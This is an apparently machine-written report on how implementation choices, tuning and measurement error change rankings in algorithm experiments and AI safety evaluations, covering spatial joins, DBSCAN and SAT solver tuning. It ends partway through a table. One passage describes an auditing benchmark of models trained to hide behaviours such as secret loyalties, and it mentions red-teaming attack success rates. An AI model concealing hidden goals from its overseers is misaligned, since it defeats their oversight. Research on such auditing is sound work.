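# Implementation Details, Tuning Effort and the Ranking of AI Safety Evaluation Methods

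## What is being ranked, and what counts as an implementation detail?

Experimental algorithmics studies algorithms by running them, alongside mathematical analysis. AI safety evaluation tests AI systems for unsafe behaviour or dangerous capability. The two fields have little contact, but both produce rankings, such as which sorting method is faster or which model is safer. In both, someone has to write a program before measuring anything, and the program contains many choices that the original idea leaves open.

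Algorithm researchers know that implementation choices can decide which method ranks first. In one comparison of methods for spatial joins (finding which objects in a large set lie near one another), reimplementing the slowest algorithm made it the fastest. Whether safety rankings can change in the same way depends on what they rank and how many such choices they involve.

### Algorithms and programs

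An algorithm is an abstract recipe, and an implementation is a concrete program that carries it out. Catherine McGeoch's *A Guide to Experimental Algorithmics* (2012) places both on a "scale of instantiation", ordered by how much detail a description contains. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, can appear on that scale as pseudocode, C++ source code, machine code for one family of processors, or a process running on a particular computer that may be busy with other work. Each step down the scale adds decisions that the pseudocode doesn't contain.

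Mathematical analysis works near the top. It usually produces a growth rate, which is how fast running time rises with input size n. In an earlier article, *Experimental Algorithmics* (2007), McGeoch gives the standard example: the sorting algorithm Quicksort needs at most cn² machine instructions to sort n numbers, "for some unspecified constant c". The proof holds whatever the value of c, called the constant factor, and the implementation largely determines that value. Even an instruction count predicts running time poorly, because fetching a number from memory can take several orders of magnitude longer than any single instruction, depending on where the number is stored.

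An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly will be faster on large enough inputs, even if its implementation is much slower. McGeoch's book describes the programmer Jon Bentley's comparison of two algorithms for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The first, whose running time grows with n³, ran as tuned C code on a 533 MHz machine. The second, whose running time grows with n, ran in interpreted Basic on a 2 MHz home computer. The second overtook the first at n = 5,800. Anyone who tested only shorter lists would have reported the opposite order, though, and when two algorithms have the same growth rate, no theorem settles which is faster at large n. Safety evaluation also lacks such a theorem, because nobody has proved that one way of attacking a model must beat another once the test is big enough.

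Bernard Moret's *Towards a Discipline of Experimental Algorithmics* lists the quality of the coding ("consistency and sophistication of programmers") among the sources of bias in experimental comparisons of algorithms, along with the machine, the compiler and the choice of inputs.

### One test item, seven choices

A safety evaluation also has to be implemented before it can run. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's software framework for writing evaluations, each evaluation has three parts: a dataset of test items, a "solver" that gets the model to answer each item, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. A finer division has seven parts: test items, prompt template, model, scaffold, sampling settings, grader, and aggregation into a score.

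In a hypothetical example, a library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels and must never give away an ending. In the novel *The Salt Stair*, the murderer is Dr Harrow, the victim's physician. The test item is: "Who killed the lighthouse keeper in *The Salt Stair*?" A reply that reveals the culprit counts as unsafe. Two teams set out to run "the ending test".

The two teams may first differ over which items to include. One runs the whole collection of questions, while the other, short of money, runs a sample that happens to contain a high share of blunt ones. They may also differ in the prompt template, the fixed text and layout around each item. The first team sends the bare question. The second puts "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it, which makes it look like part of a quiz, and a model that would have refused to answer a library visitor might answer the same question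 in that format.

Even the model being evaluated often varies. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, warns that different providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may store the model's weights at lower precision or let it handle less text.

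The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up tasks or calls it repeatedly. The first team calls the model once, while the second builds an agent that can search the library catalogue and open the book. One of Inspect's own examples, a hacking exercise, gives the model two tools, three attempts and at most 30 messages, all numbers that could have been set differently. Sampling settings include the temperature (how random the replies are), the effort the model spends on reasoning, and the maximum length of a reply. A limit of 20 tokens (word fragments) could cut the chatbot off just before it names Dr Harrow, and the item would then count as safe.

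A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, then judges the reply. Suppose the first team's code searches for the word "Harrow". It will mark "I can't tell you whether it was Harrow" as a leak and miss the hint in "look closely at her physician". The second team uses a language model, which catches the hint but makes other errors. With one of Inspect's standard model graders, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another model, so a team that ranks ten models on the default setting has used ten different graders.

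Finally, the teams can aggregate replies differently. Each team collects ten replies to the question and finds one leak. The item scores 0.1 for unsafe behaviour if the team averages over replies, 1 if any leak counts, and 0 under a majority rule.

With just two options at each of the seven links, there are 128 possible configurations, or full sets of choices. Readers can seldom tell which configuration produced a published number. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 publicly reported results on AI models of all kinds and found that 96.5% of the distinct model-and-metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The length limit was missing from 95.6% of them and the temperature from 93.9%. Different parties had rarely tested the same model on the same benchmark, but where several organisations had reported on the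 same measure, 94 of 181 groups of results disagreed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these disagreements will be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, and a difference in scores needn't change any model's rank. Still, the disagreements suggest that the choices along the chain affect scores.

A choice can be treated as an implementation detail if two teams could make it differently and both truthfully report that they had run the same method. Templates, token limits and grading code usually qualify, but switching to another set of tests does not. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) scored 26 small language models on five safety test suites and found that the rankings varied substantially across three of them. This matters to anyone choosing a model, but the variation is between different tests, not between implementations of the same test.

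Aggregation and budget (the number of attempts, tokens or computing hours a method may use) are borderline implementation details, because changing them can change the question being asked. Whether a chatbot leaks on a typical try is a different question from whether it ever leaks in ten tries. Yet researchers publish the answers to both as "attack success rate", and readers compare them in one table. Because this report studies how rankings go wrong, it counts aggregation and budget as implementation details.

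### Three rankings

People who speak of ranking in AI safety may mean any of three things.

The most familiar kind of ranking orders models by their scores on one evaluation. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) ranks 14 models by mean safety score. A language model grades each response, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tie for first at 1.00, and the last model scores 0.17. The nine models from fifth to thirteenth place are close together, with scores between 0.64 and 0.48.

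Red-teaming methods, which try to make a model produce behaviour its developer wants to prevent, are usually ranked by attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the grader counts the method as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a team that tries its new method and an older one on the same system and gets rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The higher rate doesn't by itself show that the new method is better, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of this sort don't support that conclusion.

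Researchers also rank detectors, which flag unsafe or deceptive behaviour, by their accuracy. Auditing tools help an investigator find out what is wrong with a model, and *AuditBench* (2026) ranks them by how often an AI agent succeeds when using them. The agent investigates 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, which the models do not disclose when asked directly. The most successful tools were scaffolded calls to auxiliary models that write varied prompts for the target model. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did better with tools that only send the model text. The benchmark therefore measures how well each tool works with one particular agent, and the design of that agent is an implementation choice.

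McGeoch's book distinguishes between a program as the subject of an experiment and a program as the apparatus. When evaluators rank models, the model is the subject and the rest of the chain is apparatus. When they rank red-teaming methods, the attacking prompts and the work that went into refining them are part of the subject, while the target model and the grader are apparatus. When they rank detectors, the subject is much like a grader.

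The parallel with algorithms is closest for red-teaming methods, detectors and auditing tools. Somebody must implement each of these procedures before it can be ranked, so its score reflects the implementer's skill as well as the idea. Tuning, which means choosing parameter values, prompts or code changes to improve a result, makes this problem worse because a team testing its own new method against an older one has an incentive to spend more effort on its own. This report is mainly about the rankings of these methods.

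Most decisions, however, depend on how models rank. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a Norwegian public agency that has to pick the safest of several models for guiding citizens through public services. The agency has no interest in how the attack methods rank. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards institute NIST also expects evaluations to inform procurement, but concedes that consistent practices for them are "only beginning to emerge".

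Tuning can also affect the ranking of models, through the choice of prompts. The International Network advises evaluators to grade all outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders, but it does not require the same prompt for every model. If the aim is to learn what a model can do, a poorly suited prompt reveals little, and the evaluator should look for a better one. This search is called elicitation. A fair comparison could reasonably mean using identical prompts or spending equal effort to find the best prompt for each model, and the two approaches may rank the models differently. The Network's guidance does not cover red-team testing, so it is of little direct help to anyone comparing attack methods.

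### Reversal, shift and noise

A rank reversal occurs when two compared items swap order after a change in configuration or implementation. Suppose a stricter grader rescores the two attack methods with success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. New rates of 0.50 and 0.30 would lower both scores but preserve the order, whereas rates of 0.30 and 0.35 would reverse it.

Implementation details can greatly change a method's performance without changing which method ranks first. Moret's group compared algorithms for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. One of them was Prim's algorithm with a data structure called a Fibonacci heap, and the group's last implementation of it ran nearly ten times faster than the first. That made a hopeless candidate much more competitive, but Prim's algorithm with simpler data structures still ranked first.

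What matters is whether a change hits both competitors equally. When the AIR-BENCH team replaced its 2024 prompts with new ones, the 14 models lost 0.06 on average, which sounds harmless. But DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.20 and the two leaders lost nothing, and 0.20 is more than the whole distance from fifth place to thirteenth. (New prompts are a new test, by the standard above, but a new template or grader could act just as unevenly.)

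Two items can also swap places by chance alone. Suppose two methods have true success rates of 0.52 and 0.48, and each is tested on 100 independently drawn requests. The weaker method will come out ahead in about a quarter of such experiments. With rates of 0.65 and 0.40, this would happen roughly once in ten thousand. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the problem, because replies still vary with factors such as how the provider batches requests, as the International Network notes. Statistical tools can measure this uncertainty, and one that NIST demonstrated on results from 22 frontier models often does so more precisely than current techniques.

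Repeating trials reduces random error but not systematic error. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish sampling variation from systematic mismeasurement, and stress that confidence intervals account only for the former. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a grader can put two methods in the wrong order if it errs more often on one method's outputs than on the other's. More trials with that grader will only make the wrong order look more certain. To show a genuine reversal, researchers need enough trials under both configurations to establish that each produces a stable order and that the two orders are opposite.

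The question is whether safety rankings reverse, in this sense, under changes that two competent teams might make without much thought, such as using another template, another grader or a larger budget, or tuning only one side. If they do, we also need to know how often, and how big a lead has to be before anyone can rely on it.

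## How can a rewrite turn the slowest algorithm into the fastest?

A rewrite usually changes an algorithm's constant factor but not its growth rate. If two algorithms have similar growth rates, a modest change in one constant can change which one is faster.

### Where two cost curves cross

Suppose algorithm A takes 100n steps to process n items, and algorithm B takes 2n log₂ n. The logarithm log₂ n is the number of times you have to halve n to get down to 1. It grows slowly, from about 20 for a million items to about 30 for a billion. A has the better growth rate, because it always takes 100 steps per item, while the number B takes keeps rising. But B only reaches 100 steps per item when log₂ n is 50, at n = 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion items. Stored as 8-byte numbers, that many items would fill 9 petabytes, so B is faster on any list that fits in one computer's memory.

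If somebody rewrites A to take 50n steps, the two algorithms take the same number of steps when log₂ n is 25, which is at 2²⁵ or about 34 million items. A laptop can easily hold that many. Halving A's constant again, to 25, would bring the crossover point below 6,000 items.

In general, the step counts a·n and b·n log₂ n are equal at n = 2^(a/b), so the crossover point depends exponentially on the ratio of the two constants. The crossover is this sensitive only because the growth rates are so close. If B took 2n² steps instead, the crossover would be at n = 50 with A's original constant, and halving that constant would move it only to 25.

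An experimenter who tests at a single size can't see how each algorithm's running time grows. At a million items, B takes about 40 steps per item, and A takes 2.5 times as many before the rewrite and 25% more after it. If one more improvement brings A below 40 steps per item, A ranks first, although its growth rate has not changed.

### Simple Grid, from last to first

The spatial-join reversal mentioned earlier is a measured example. The task resembles a simulation of 50,000 objects moving around a square map. At every time step, or tick, the program looks up everything inside a rectangle for half of the objects, and updates the position or speed of half. Sowell and colleagues had compared ten techniques for this task in 2013, after optimising them for main memory. In *Spatial Joins in Main Memory*, Šidlauskas and Jensen used the published code to rerun the family of techniques that had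 performed best on average. Each of these builds an index, a structure for finding nearby objects quickly.

They got the same order as before. Three indexes (the R-Tree, the CR-Tree and the Linearized KD-Trie) were nearly tied at the top. Simple Grid was last by a wide margin, behind even a baseline that just sorts the objects by one coordinate and uses binary search.

Simple Grid divides the map into equal square cells. Each cell has a chain of "buckets", small containers that record which objects are in the cell. To answer a query, the program examines the cells that the query rectangle touches. Šidlauskas and Jensen kept this design and made four changes.

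The first change was to the data layout. In the original program, each bucket led to a chain of small records that pointed to the objects, which took 32 bytes per object. The new version stores the pointers directly in the bucket, which takes 12 bytes per object and saves one jump through memory for every object examined.

Next they changed the query loop. For each query, the original program checked whether the rectangle touched each cell in the grid. The new version calculates from the rectangle's corners which cells overlap it, and visits only those.

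Finally, they retuned the two parameters, raising the bucket size from 4 entries to 20 and the number of cells along each side of the grid from 13 to 64. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version | Query time per tick (seconds) | Speed-up from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Grid, original code | 0.559 | |
| with new data layout | 0.494 | 1.13 |
| with new query loop | 0.381 | 1.30 |
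| with buckets of 20 | 0.277 | 1.38 |
| with 64 cells per side | 0.093 | 2.98 |
| CR-Tree, the best rival | 0.096 | |

Queries take up most of each tick. Including the time to build and update the index, each tick takes about 0.095 seconds with the new Simple Grid and 0.106 with the CR-Tree. The grid's total is lower because a grid is much faster to build.

Processor counters help explain the improvement. Over the whole run, the number of instructions fell from 171 billion to 37 billion. Cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from somewhere slower than the small, fast memory close to it, also fell. First-level misses went from 8.8 billion to 1.1 billion, and misses at the third and last level from 325 million to 67 million. The average instruction took 1.13 processor cycles instead of 1.32. Together, these changes reduced the total number of cycles by a factor of about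 5.4, of which a factor of 4.6 comes from executing fewer instructions and less than 1.2 from executing them faster. The new program is therefore faster mainly because it executes fewer instructions, despite the attention that Šidlauskas and Jensen give to memory layout. Profiling tools can mislead, but probably not by enough to change that conclusion.

### Why the first round of tuning missed it

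Sowell and colleagues had tuned the original Simple Grid by searching for its best parameter values. Šidlauskas and Jensen repeated the search on their own machine and found that the same values, 4 and 13, were best for that code.

A fine grid was a bad choice with the old query loop because the loop checked every cell for every query. With 13 cells per side, that was 169 cells. With 64 per side it would have been 4,096, or about 100 million checks per tick for 25,000 queries. Once the program visited only the cells that overlapped the query, a fine grid worked well, since smaller cells contain fewer irrelevant objects. The default map is 22,000 units wide. If the stated query size of 400 is the side of a square, a query on the coarse grid typically examines one or two cells with about 300 objects each, and finds about 17 matches. On the fine grid it examines around five cells with 12 objects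 each.

Bucket size likewise made no difference in the original program, where the bucket held a chain of scattered records. It mattered after the layout changed, because a larger bucket kept more of the pointers side by side in memory, where the processor can fetch them together.

The two code changes made queries about 1.5 times faster, and retuning then made them another 4 times faster. Changing the code but keeping the published parameters would have left Simple Grid at 0.381 seconds, still far behind the three leaders, and retuning the original code would have gained nothing. The original search also stopped at 32 cells per side, so it could not have tried 64. A claim that a baseline was tuned therefore applies only to the version of the code that was tuned. Something similar could happen with a red-teaming method if the best prompt template for one version of its code is a poor choice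 for the next.

### What the reversal doesn't prove

The experiment establishes that the published order was unstable, but not that grids are better than trees. Šidlauskas and Jensen did not rewrite the R-Tree, the CR-Tree or the KD-Trie with the same care as Simple Grid. They only retuned the parameters of those programs. The new Simple Grid beats the CR-Tree by 3% on queries and by about 10% overall, and the published figures are averages with no measure of spread. After a sixfold improvement in Simple Grid, it would be surprising if nobody could get another 10% out of the others. The grid also had the benefit of expert attention, since Šidlauskas had co-written an earlier comparison of trees and grids, and the improvements to Simple Grid draw on it. Šidlauskas and Jensen claim little more than this themselves, arguing that timings of programs are weak evidence about the algorithms behind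 them.

Both the old and the new query loop fit the published description of Simple Grid, which required only that the search examine every cell that intersects the query region. A team could truthfully report either program as Simple Grid, though the new loop is arguably a different algorithm, because it checks only cells that overlap the query, while the number of cells the old loop checks grows with the size of the grid. Šidlauskas and Jensen chose not to copy the objects' coordinates into the buckets, because all the techniques in the comparison worked with pointers to the data. Copying them would probably have made the grid faster still, but it would have been harder to defend than the new loop.

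They argue that such reversals are more likely in main memory than on disk. If a program spends most of its time waiting for a disk, saving a few instructions makes little difference. When the data is already in memory, the program doesn't have to wait for the disk, so the efficiency of its code has a larger effect on its running time.

### One algorithm in many packages

Evidence from data-mining software suggests that large gaps between implementations are common, so Simple Grid may not have been just one clumsy program among ten. Much of this evidence concerns DBSCAN, a widely used algorithm for clustering, or sorting data points into groups. DBSCAN puts points in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours links them in a sufficiently dense region. The user sets the radius that counts as close and the number of neighbours that counts as dense.

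In a 2017 study, Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek timed many implementations of DBSCAN and other algorithms. Neukirchen reports in *Elephant against Goliath* that they found a speed difference of about 10,000-fold between DBSCAN programs that all run on a single processor core. Programming language explained only part of this difference, since a C++ version was about ten times faster than a comparable Java version.

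A small piece of code can have a large effect if the program runs it often enough. Kriegel and his co-authors also compared two versions of the function that calculates the distance between two points. Using the one written in interpreted Python, which the computer translates as it runs, was 500 times slower than using the compiled one supplied with the library, although both used the same formula. A simple DBSCAN program compares every point with every other, so 110,000 points require about 12 billion distance calculations, and any overhead in the function recurs each time.

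Some of the speed gap between packages widens as the data grows. Neukirchen explains that the simplest way to find a point's neighbours is to check all the other points, so total time grows with n². Storing the points in a search tree can reduce this to roughly n log n if the radius is small. *dbscan* (Hahsler, Piekenbrock and Doran, 2019) compared seven open-source packages and found that five had such an index, while Weka and fpc had none. Both kinds of program are legitimately called DBSCAN, but using one without an index as the baseline makes a new method look better as the dataset gets larger.

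One response is to implement all the competing algorithms in a single framework, so that they share as much code as possible. Achtert, Kriegel and Zimek presented their software for this purpose in *ELKI*. Even within one framework, which of two algorithms is faster can depend on the version used. The ELKI project timed successive versions of its software on one machine, using 110,250 image records. DBSCAN without an index took 3,141 seconds in version 0.1 and 443 seconds in version 0.6.5. The developers attribute much of the improvement to version 0.4, which removed many of the places where Java wraps plain numbers in objects.

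The same timings contain a rank reversal. In version 0.2, DBSCAN with an index took 303 seconds, and k-means, another clustering algorithm, took 126. By version 0.6.5, DBSCAN took 34 seconds and k-means 87. The k-means time has a standard deviation of about 20 seconds between runs, which is unlikely to account for either lead. The two algorithms produce different kinds of clusters, so nobody would choose between them on speed alone. Still, two researchers who timed them a few versions apart would have published opposite rankings without either being biased or making a mistake.

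Comparisons between packages are worse. On the same data and without an index, DBSCAN took 5,090 seconds in Weka and 478 in ELKI. Weka's developers later made their version eight times faster by removing unnecessary safety checks, which would close most of the gap if the gain held for this dataset. Weka's documentation warns against using its DBSCAN as a reference for runtime benchmarks. The largest gap in ELKI's comparison was for the Local Outlier Factor, an algorithm that looks for points much more isolated than their neighbours. It ran 280 times faster in ELKI than in an R package.

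The ELKI developers conclude from this that implementation alone can explain even a hundredfold difference. They have an interest in showing that their own software is fast, but the conclusion also undercuts any claim that ELKI's algorithms are better because ELKI runs them faster. By that standard, beating somebody else's program by a factor of five, or even fifty, is very little evidence that a new algorithm is better. Mendling, Leopold and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* that implementation choices can change performance by orders of magnitude even when hardware and system software are held constant. They argue that researchers want to learn about designs, but the results come from running implementations.

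Programs that share a name may compute different things. Neukirchen found that the package "DBSCAN On Spark" replaces the circular neighbourhood around each point with square grid cells and returns wrong clusters. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* found a subtler difference between two popular Python libraries.

In this 2025 study, SciPy's version of k-means was faster than scikit-learn's on every dataset, although only scikit-learn's can run in parallel. The clusters were of similar quality on all but one artificial dataset. There, SciPy's version produced a worse solution with the same settings, which a ranking by speed alone would not show.

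Incomplete software can also damage an algorithm's reputation. OPTICS, a relative of DBSCAN, can find clusters of different densities, but most of the packages Hahsler and colleagues surveyed lacked the step that extracts them. Several papers describe OPTICS as unable to find such clusters, and some present new algorithms to fill the supposed gap. Hahsler and colleagues suspect the incomplete packages caused the confusion.

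### When the growth rate settles the order

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the slope of an algorithm's line shows its growth rate, and the line's height shows its constant factor. Faster code with the same growth rate lowers the line without changing its slope. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) uses such a graph for eight clustering algorithms from one library. Their growth ranges from roughly linear, for k-means, to quadratic. The paper presents the graph as an overview, not a direct comparison of particular algorithms, because implementation affects running time so much.

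If one algorithm's running time grows faster than another's and the dataset is large enough, no plausible rewrite will change their order. *Exact clustering in linear time* (2017) compares MIMOSA, whose running time grows linearly, with a standard algorithm whose time grows roughly with the square of the number of items. The standard program was faster up to about 70 items, then fell steadily behind, taking nearly 29 hours to cluster 250,000. By extrapolation, it would need about 5.2 years to cluster 10 million items, some 55,000 times longer than MIMOSA. Speeding it up 280-fold, the largest gap in ELKI's comparison, would still leave it about 200 times slower. Even a 10,000-fold gain, as large as the whole range that Kriegel and his co-authors found for DBSCAN, would leave it more than five times slower. At 100 million items, the gap would be about ten times wider.

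Memory use can decide a comparison before running time does. For n records, ELKI's program for single-link clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups, needs time proportional to n² and memory proportional to n, while the versions in Weka and R need time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². On the 110,250 image records, ELKI's program finished in about ten minutes, but the other two failed because the table of distances was too big for them. Had they run, they would have needed on the order of 100,000 times as many steps, a gap too large for good coding to be expected to close.

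A growth rate is decisive, however, only if it describes the inputs people actually use. Most published growth rates are worst-case guarantees, and a dispute over DBSCAN shows how much these can differ from running times in practice. In 2015 Gan and Tao proved that, for points in three or more dimensions, no algorithm can guarantee to find DBSCAN's clusters in time proportional to n log n, although many authors had assumed this was possible. They concluded that DBSCAN was impractical even for moderately large datasets, and proposed a faster, approximate method to replace it on big data.

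In *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* (2017), Schubert, Sander and colleagues accepted the proof but disputed the conclusion. They reran Gan and Tao's compiled program on the same data. The original experiments had all used a radius of at least 5,000. On a dataset of household records, a radius that large put more than 99% of the points into a single cluster, which is useless for finding groups. Schubert and colleagues judged the interesting range to be 100 to 500, where indexes made DBSCAN 10 to 1,000 times faster than checking every pair. At every radius below 2,000, the new method was slower than two older ones that Gan and Tao had also implemented, one of them DBSCAN with an R-tree.

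Schubert's four co-authors invented DBSCAN, so they had a stake in the result. But they could hardly have produced this reversal by writing better code for their own algorithm, because Gan and Tao had written all three programs and only the radius was different.

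## How do algorithm researchers keep tuning and measurement error from deciding the winner?

Researchers who compare algorithms by experiment have debated since at least the 1990s how to keep a parameter such as the DBSCAN radius, or the skill of one programmer, from deciding which algorithm wins. Their most ambitious remedy is to have the same software tune every competitor for the same number of hours. When the organisers of one contest did this, tuning changed the winner in all seven events.

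### Polished code or plain code

Mathematical analysis often fails to predict how well heuristic search methods perform. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) compares most experiments on these methods to track meets. A researcher races an idea against known programs on standard test problems and publishes if it wins. Hooker's main complaint is that a race shows which program is faster but not why, because each program contains many clever devices and nobody can tell which of them made the difference.

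Hooker also doubts that anyone can make such races fair. Correcting for different machines is easy, but correcting for coding skill, tuning and effort is much harder. If researchers tune a new program to the test problems, they should presumably tune the old one too, but Hooker sees no way to decide how much. The older method can also have the advantage. Simplex programs for linear programming had decades of work behind them, and some researchers suspected that rival interior-point methods survived only because they appeared before a recent improvement in simplex programs. Had they appeared a couple of years later, the first interior-point programs might have looked too slow to pursue.

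Hooker proposes controlled experiments instead, using the satisfiability problem (SAT) as an example. The problem is to find out whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a set of logical formulas makes every formula true. For instance, no assignment satisfies all four of "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". Many SAT solvers set one variable to true, simplify the remaining formulas, and try false if that fails. This produces a tree of cases, and a branching rule determines which variable to set next.

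Hooker and a co-author tested two explanations of why some branching rules work better than others. One was that good rules choose the case most likely to have a solution, but experiments refuted its predictions. The other was that good rules simplify the remaining formulas most, and its predictions held up. They used plain solvers, slower than the best published ones, because extra devices would have obscured the effect of the rule. Both explanations concerned the size of the search tree, so they counted its nodes instead of timing the solvers. In an experiment like this, coding skill hardly matters, and researchers can vary the parameter settings and study their effects.

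Johnson (2001), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, asks researchers to use reasonably efficient implementations. Johnson objects when researchers who can't match a rival's speed-up tricks switch them off in the rival's program and compare two plain versions. The same trick may help one algorithm more than the other, and nobody can tell how much without implementing it. Slow programs also limit an experiment to small inputs, which can mislead. Johnson once concluded from lists of 200 items that Best Fit, a rule for packing items into bins, was on average 5.6% worse than optimal. Later experiments with 100,000 items or more suggested that the gap vanishes as lists grow, and another researcher then proved it.

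Johnson asks for "reasonably efficient" code, meaning code about as good as people would use in practice, to within a constant factor, and warns against polishing it to save the last 10%. Johnson also suggests that an algorithm can often count as competitive if its running time is within a factor of two of another's. The rewritten Simple Grid and the CR-Tree were tied by that standard.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two kinds of experiment support different claims. Johnson shares Hooker's low opinion of what he calls "horse race" papers, which he considers closer to product testing than to science. Plain code can isolate the effect of one device, but it can't show which method a user should choose, because devices interact. In Simple Grid, for example, small cells helped only after the query loop had improved. Comparing polished programs can show which one to use,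 without showing which of its parts account for its performance. Building the efficient program and then removing its components one at a time gives some of both kinds of evidence. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, recommend such ablation studies as a source of baselines.

McGeoch says an experimenter can study an algorithm at any level of detail, as long as the measurements suit that level. She also treats tuning as a separate, skilled stage of design. In the chapter *Tuning Algorithms, Tuning Code* (2012), she explains that tuning exploits what theory leaves out, such as constant factors, secondary costs and the inputs that typically occur. Her book separates algorithm tuning, which changes a method's high-level structure, from code tuning, which changes low-level features such as loops and procedure calls.

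Speed gains from different levels multiply. In McGeoch's illustration, a tenfold gain from rearranging files, a hundredfold gain from algorithm tuning, a fivefold gain from code tuning and a twofold gain from a better compiler setting together make a program 10,000 times faster. Two teams that start from the same algorithm can therefore end up with very different running times if one stops optimizing early.

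### Finding the costly step

Programmers decide where to tune by using a profiler, which shows where a running program spends its time. A typical profiler interrupts the program at regular intervals and records which function is running. If the function that computes distances is running in 600 of 1,000 samples, it takes about 60% of the time. Eliminating that time would make the whole program at most 2.5 times as fast, and work on any other part would gain even less. *Use of Profiling in Code Performance Tuning* explains that some profilers also count how often each function calls another, and some use the processor's counters to estimate where cache misses occur.

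Johnson also uses profiles to predict what happens on larger inputs. Suppose one part of a program takes 1,000n steps and another takes n². The second part accounts for only 9% of the work at n = 100, but 91% at n = 10,000. Long before the second part dominates the total, a profile can show that its share is growing. A profile can also reveal that a program is slow because of a defect, which is useful to know before publishing a claim that the algorithm is slow.

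Call counts, search-tree nodes and the number of distances computed are all operation counts, which measure work without depending on the clock. Researchers often compare heuristics by running each for an hour and seeing which finds the best solution. Johnson recommends using operation counts instead of a time limit. On a machine ten times faster, all the heuristics will presumably do better, but their order may change. If each program stops after a stated number of search steps, other researchers can repeat the experiment on any machine and see how the running times differ.

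Operation counts can also mislead when some operations take longer than others. Johnson describes studies of pruning (skipping unpromising parts of a search) that reported only how many subproblems each strategy examined. A strategy that examines half as many subproblems but spends three times as long on each takes 50% longer overall. Hooker proposes studying the time per subproblem as well and combining the two results. That works if someone does the second study. Otherwise, it is safer to report both counts and seconds, as Johnson asks.

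### When the clock is wrong

Timings can be repeatable and still be wrong. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) describes an example from the development of SMAC, a tuning tool. Its developers were comparing it with an older tool by using both to tune the same SAT solver. One tool gave the solver the full path of each problem file, and the other gave a shorter, relative path. This difference alone changed the solver's running time by up to 20%, even though the solver took the same number of search steps. The solver kept a copy of its command line in memory, so a longer path shifted the data stored there and changed the number of cache misses.

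Mytkowicz, Diwan, Hauswirth and Sweeney showed in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009) that such effects are common. They varied two details that don't affect what a program computes. One was the size of the Unix environment, a block of text that the operating system passes to every program and that includes the user's name. The other was the link order, the order in which compiled files are combined into the finished program. Both affect where the program's code and data sit in memory. Running a test under a different username could change the measured performance by about 10%.

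Mytkowicz and his co-authors asked whether a higher compiler optimisation level makes programs faster, and found that these details could change the answer. The bias appeared on all three processor designs they tried, with both compilers, and in most of the test programs. They also surveyed 133 papers from leading conferences, and none of those with experimental results dealt with the bias adequately. Repeating a run in the same environment doesn't help, because the bias is the same every time. They recommended varying the environment and link order at random and averaging over many arrangements. Without such a check, a lead of a few per cent, like Simple Grid's 3% on queries, is too small to trust.

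Bigger errors can come from the rest of the computer system. Eggensperger and colleagues saw individual runs take 100 times longer than they should have because hundreds of parallel experiments were writing to one shared file system. They advise writing to a local disk and measuring processor time, which leaves out time spent waiting. But Eimer and colleagues point out that processor time would make a program that uses the file system heavily by design look faster than it is, so the choice between processor time and elapsed time depends on the claim being tested.

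### Handing the tuning to a program

More accurate timing doesn't correct for unequal tuning. Johnson objects to papers that use different parameter values for different problems and explain them only with a phrase like "after experimentation". Readers can't repeat that process, and the reported times leave out the hours spent on it. Johnson says researchers who adjust parameters to the problem must follow a stated procedure and include the time it takes in the running time.

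Automatic algorithm configuration, or automatic tuning, is such a procedure. The researcher first defines a parameter space, which lists every parameter and the values it may take, then divides a collection of similar problems into a training set and a test set, and sets a computing budget, such as two days. The tuning tool repeatedly picks a combination of values, runs the algorithm with it on some training problems, and records its performance. SMAC, for instance, builds a statistical model of these results to choose which combination to try next. When the budget runs out, the tool returns the best combination it has found, and the researcher measures its performance on the test problems, which were not used for tuning.

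To compare algorithms fairly, researchers tune all of them in the same way. Eimer and colleagues call for identical budgets, equal care for baselines, and a good reason for any difference in tuning. Each parameter space should be broad enough to contain good values. The first search for Simple Grid's parameters, for example, was too narrow.

### The solver challenge

*The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2015) describes a competition which shows that tuning every solver equally can change their ranking. The main SAT competition runs each solver with default settings chosen by its developers. The challenge instead tuned every solver separately for each family of problems, such as formulas from hardware verification. Each tuning tool had two days on four or five processor cores. The tuned solver then had five minutes for each of at least 250 unseen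 problems from the same family. The solver with the fewest timeouts across a track's families won.

The table compares the best solver under default settings with the eventual winner in each track of the two rounds. Each pair of numbers gives timeouts before and after tuning.

| Track | Test problems | Best by default | Winner after tuning | Winner's default rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 industrial | 1,208 | Riss3g, 122 → 117 | Lingeling, 136 → 115 | 4 |
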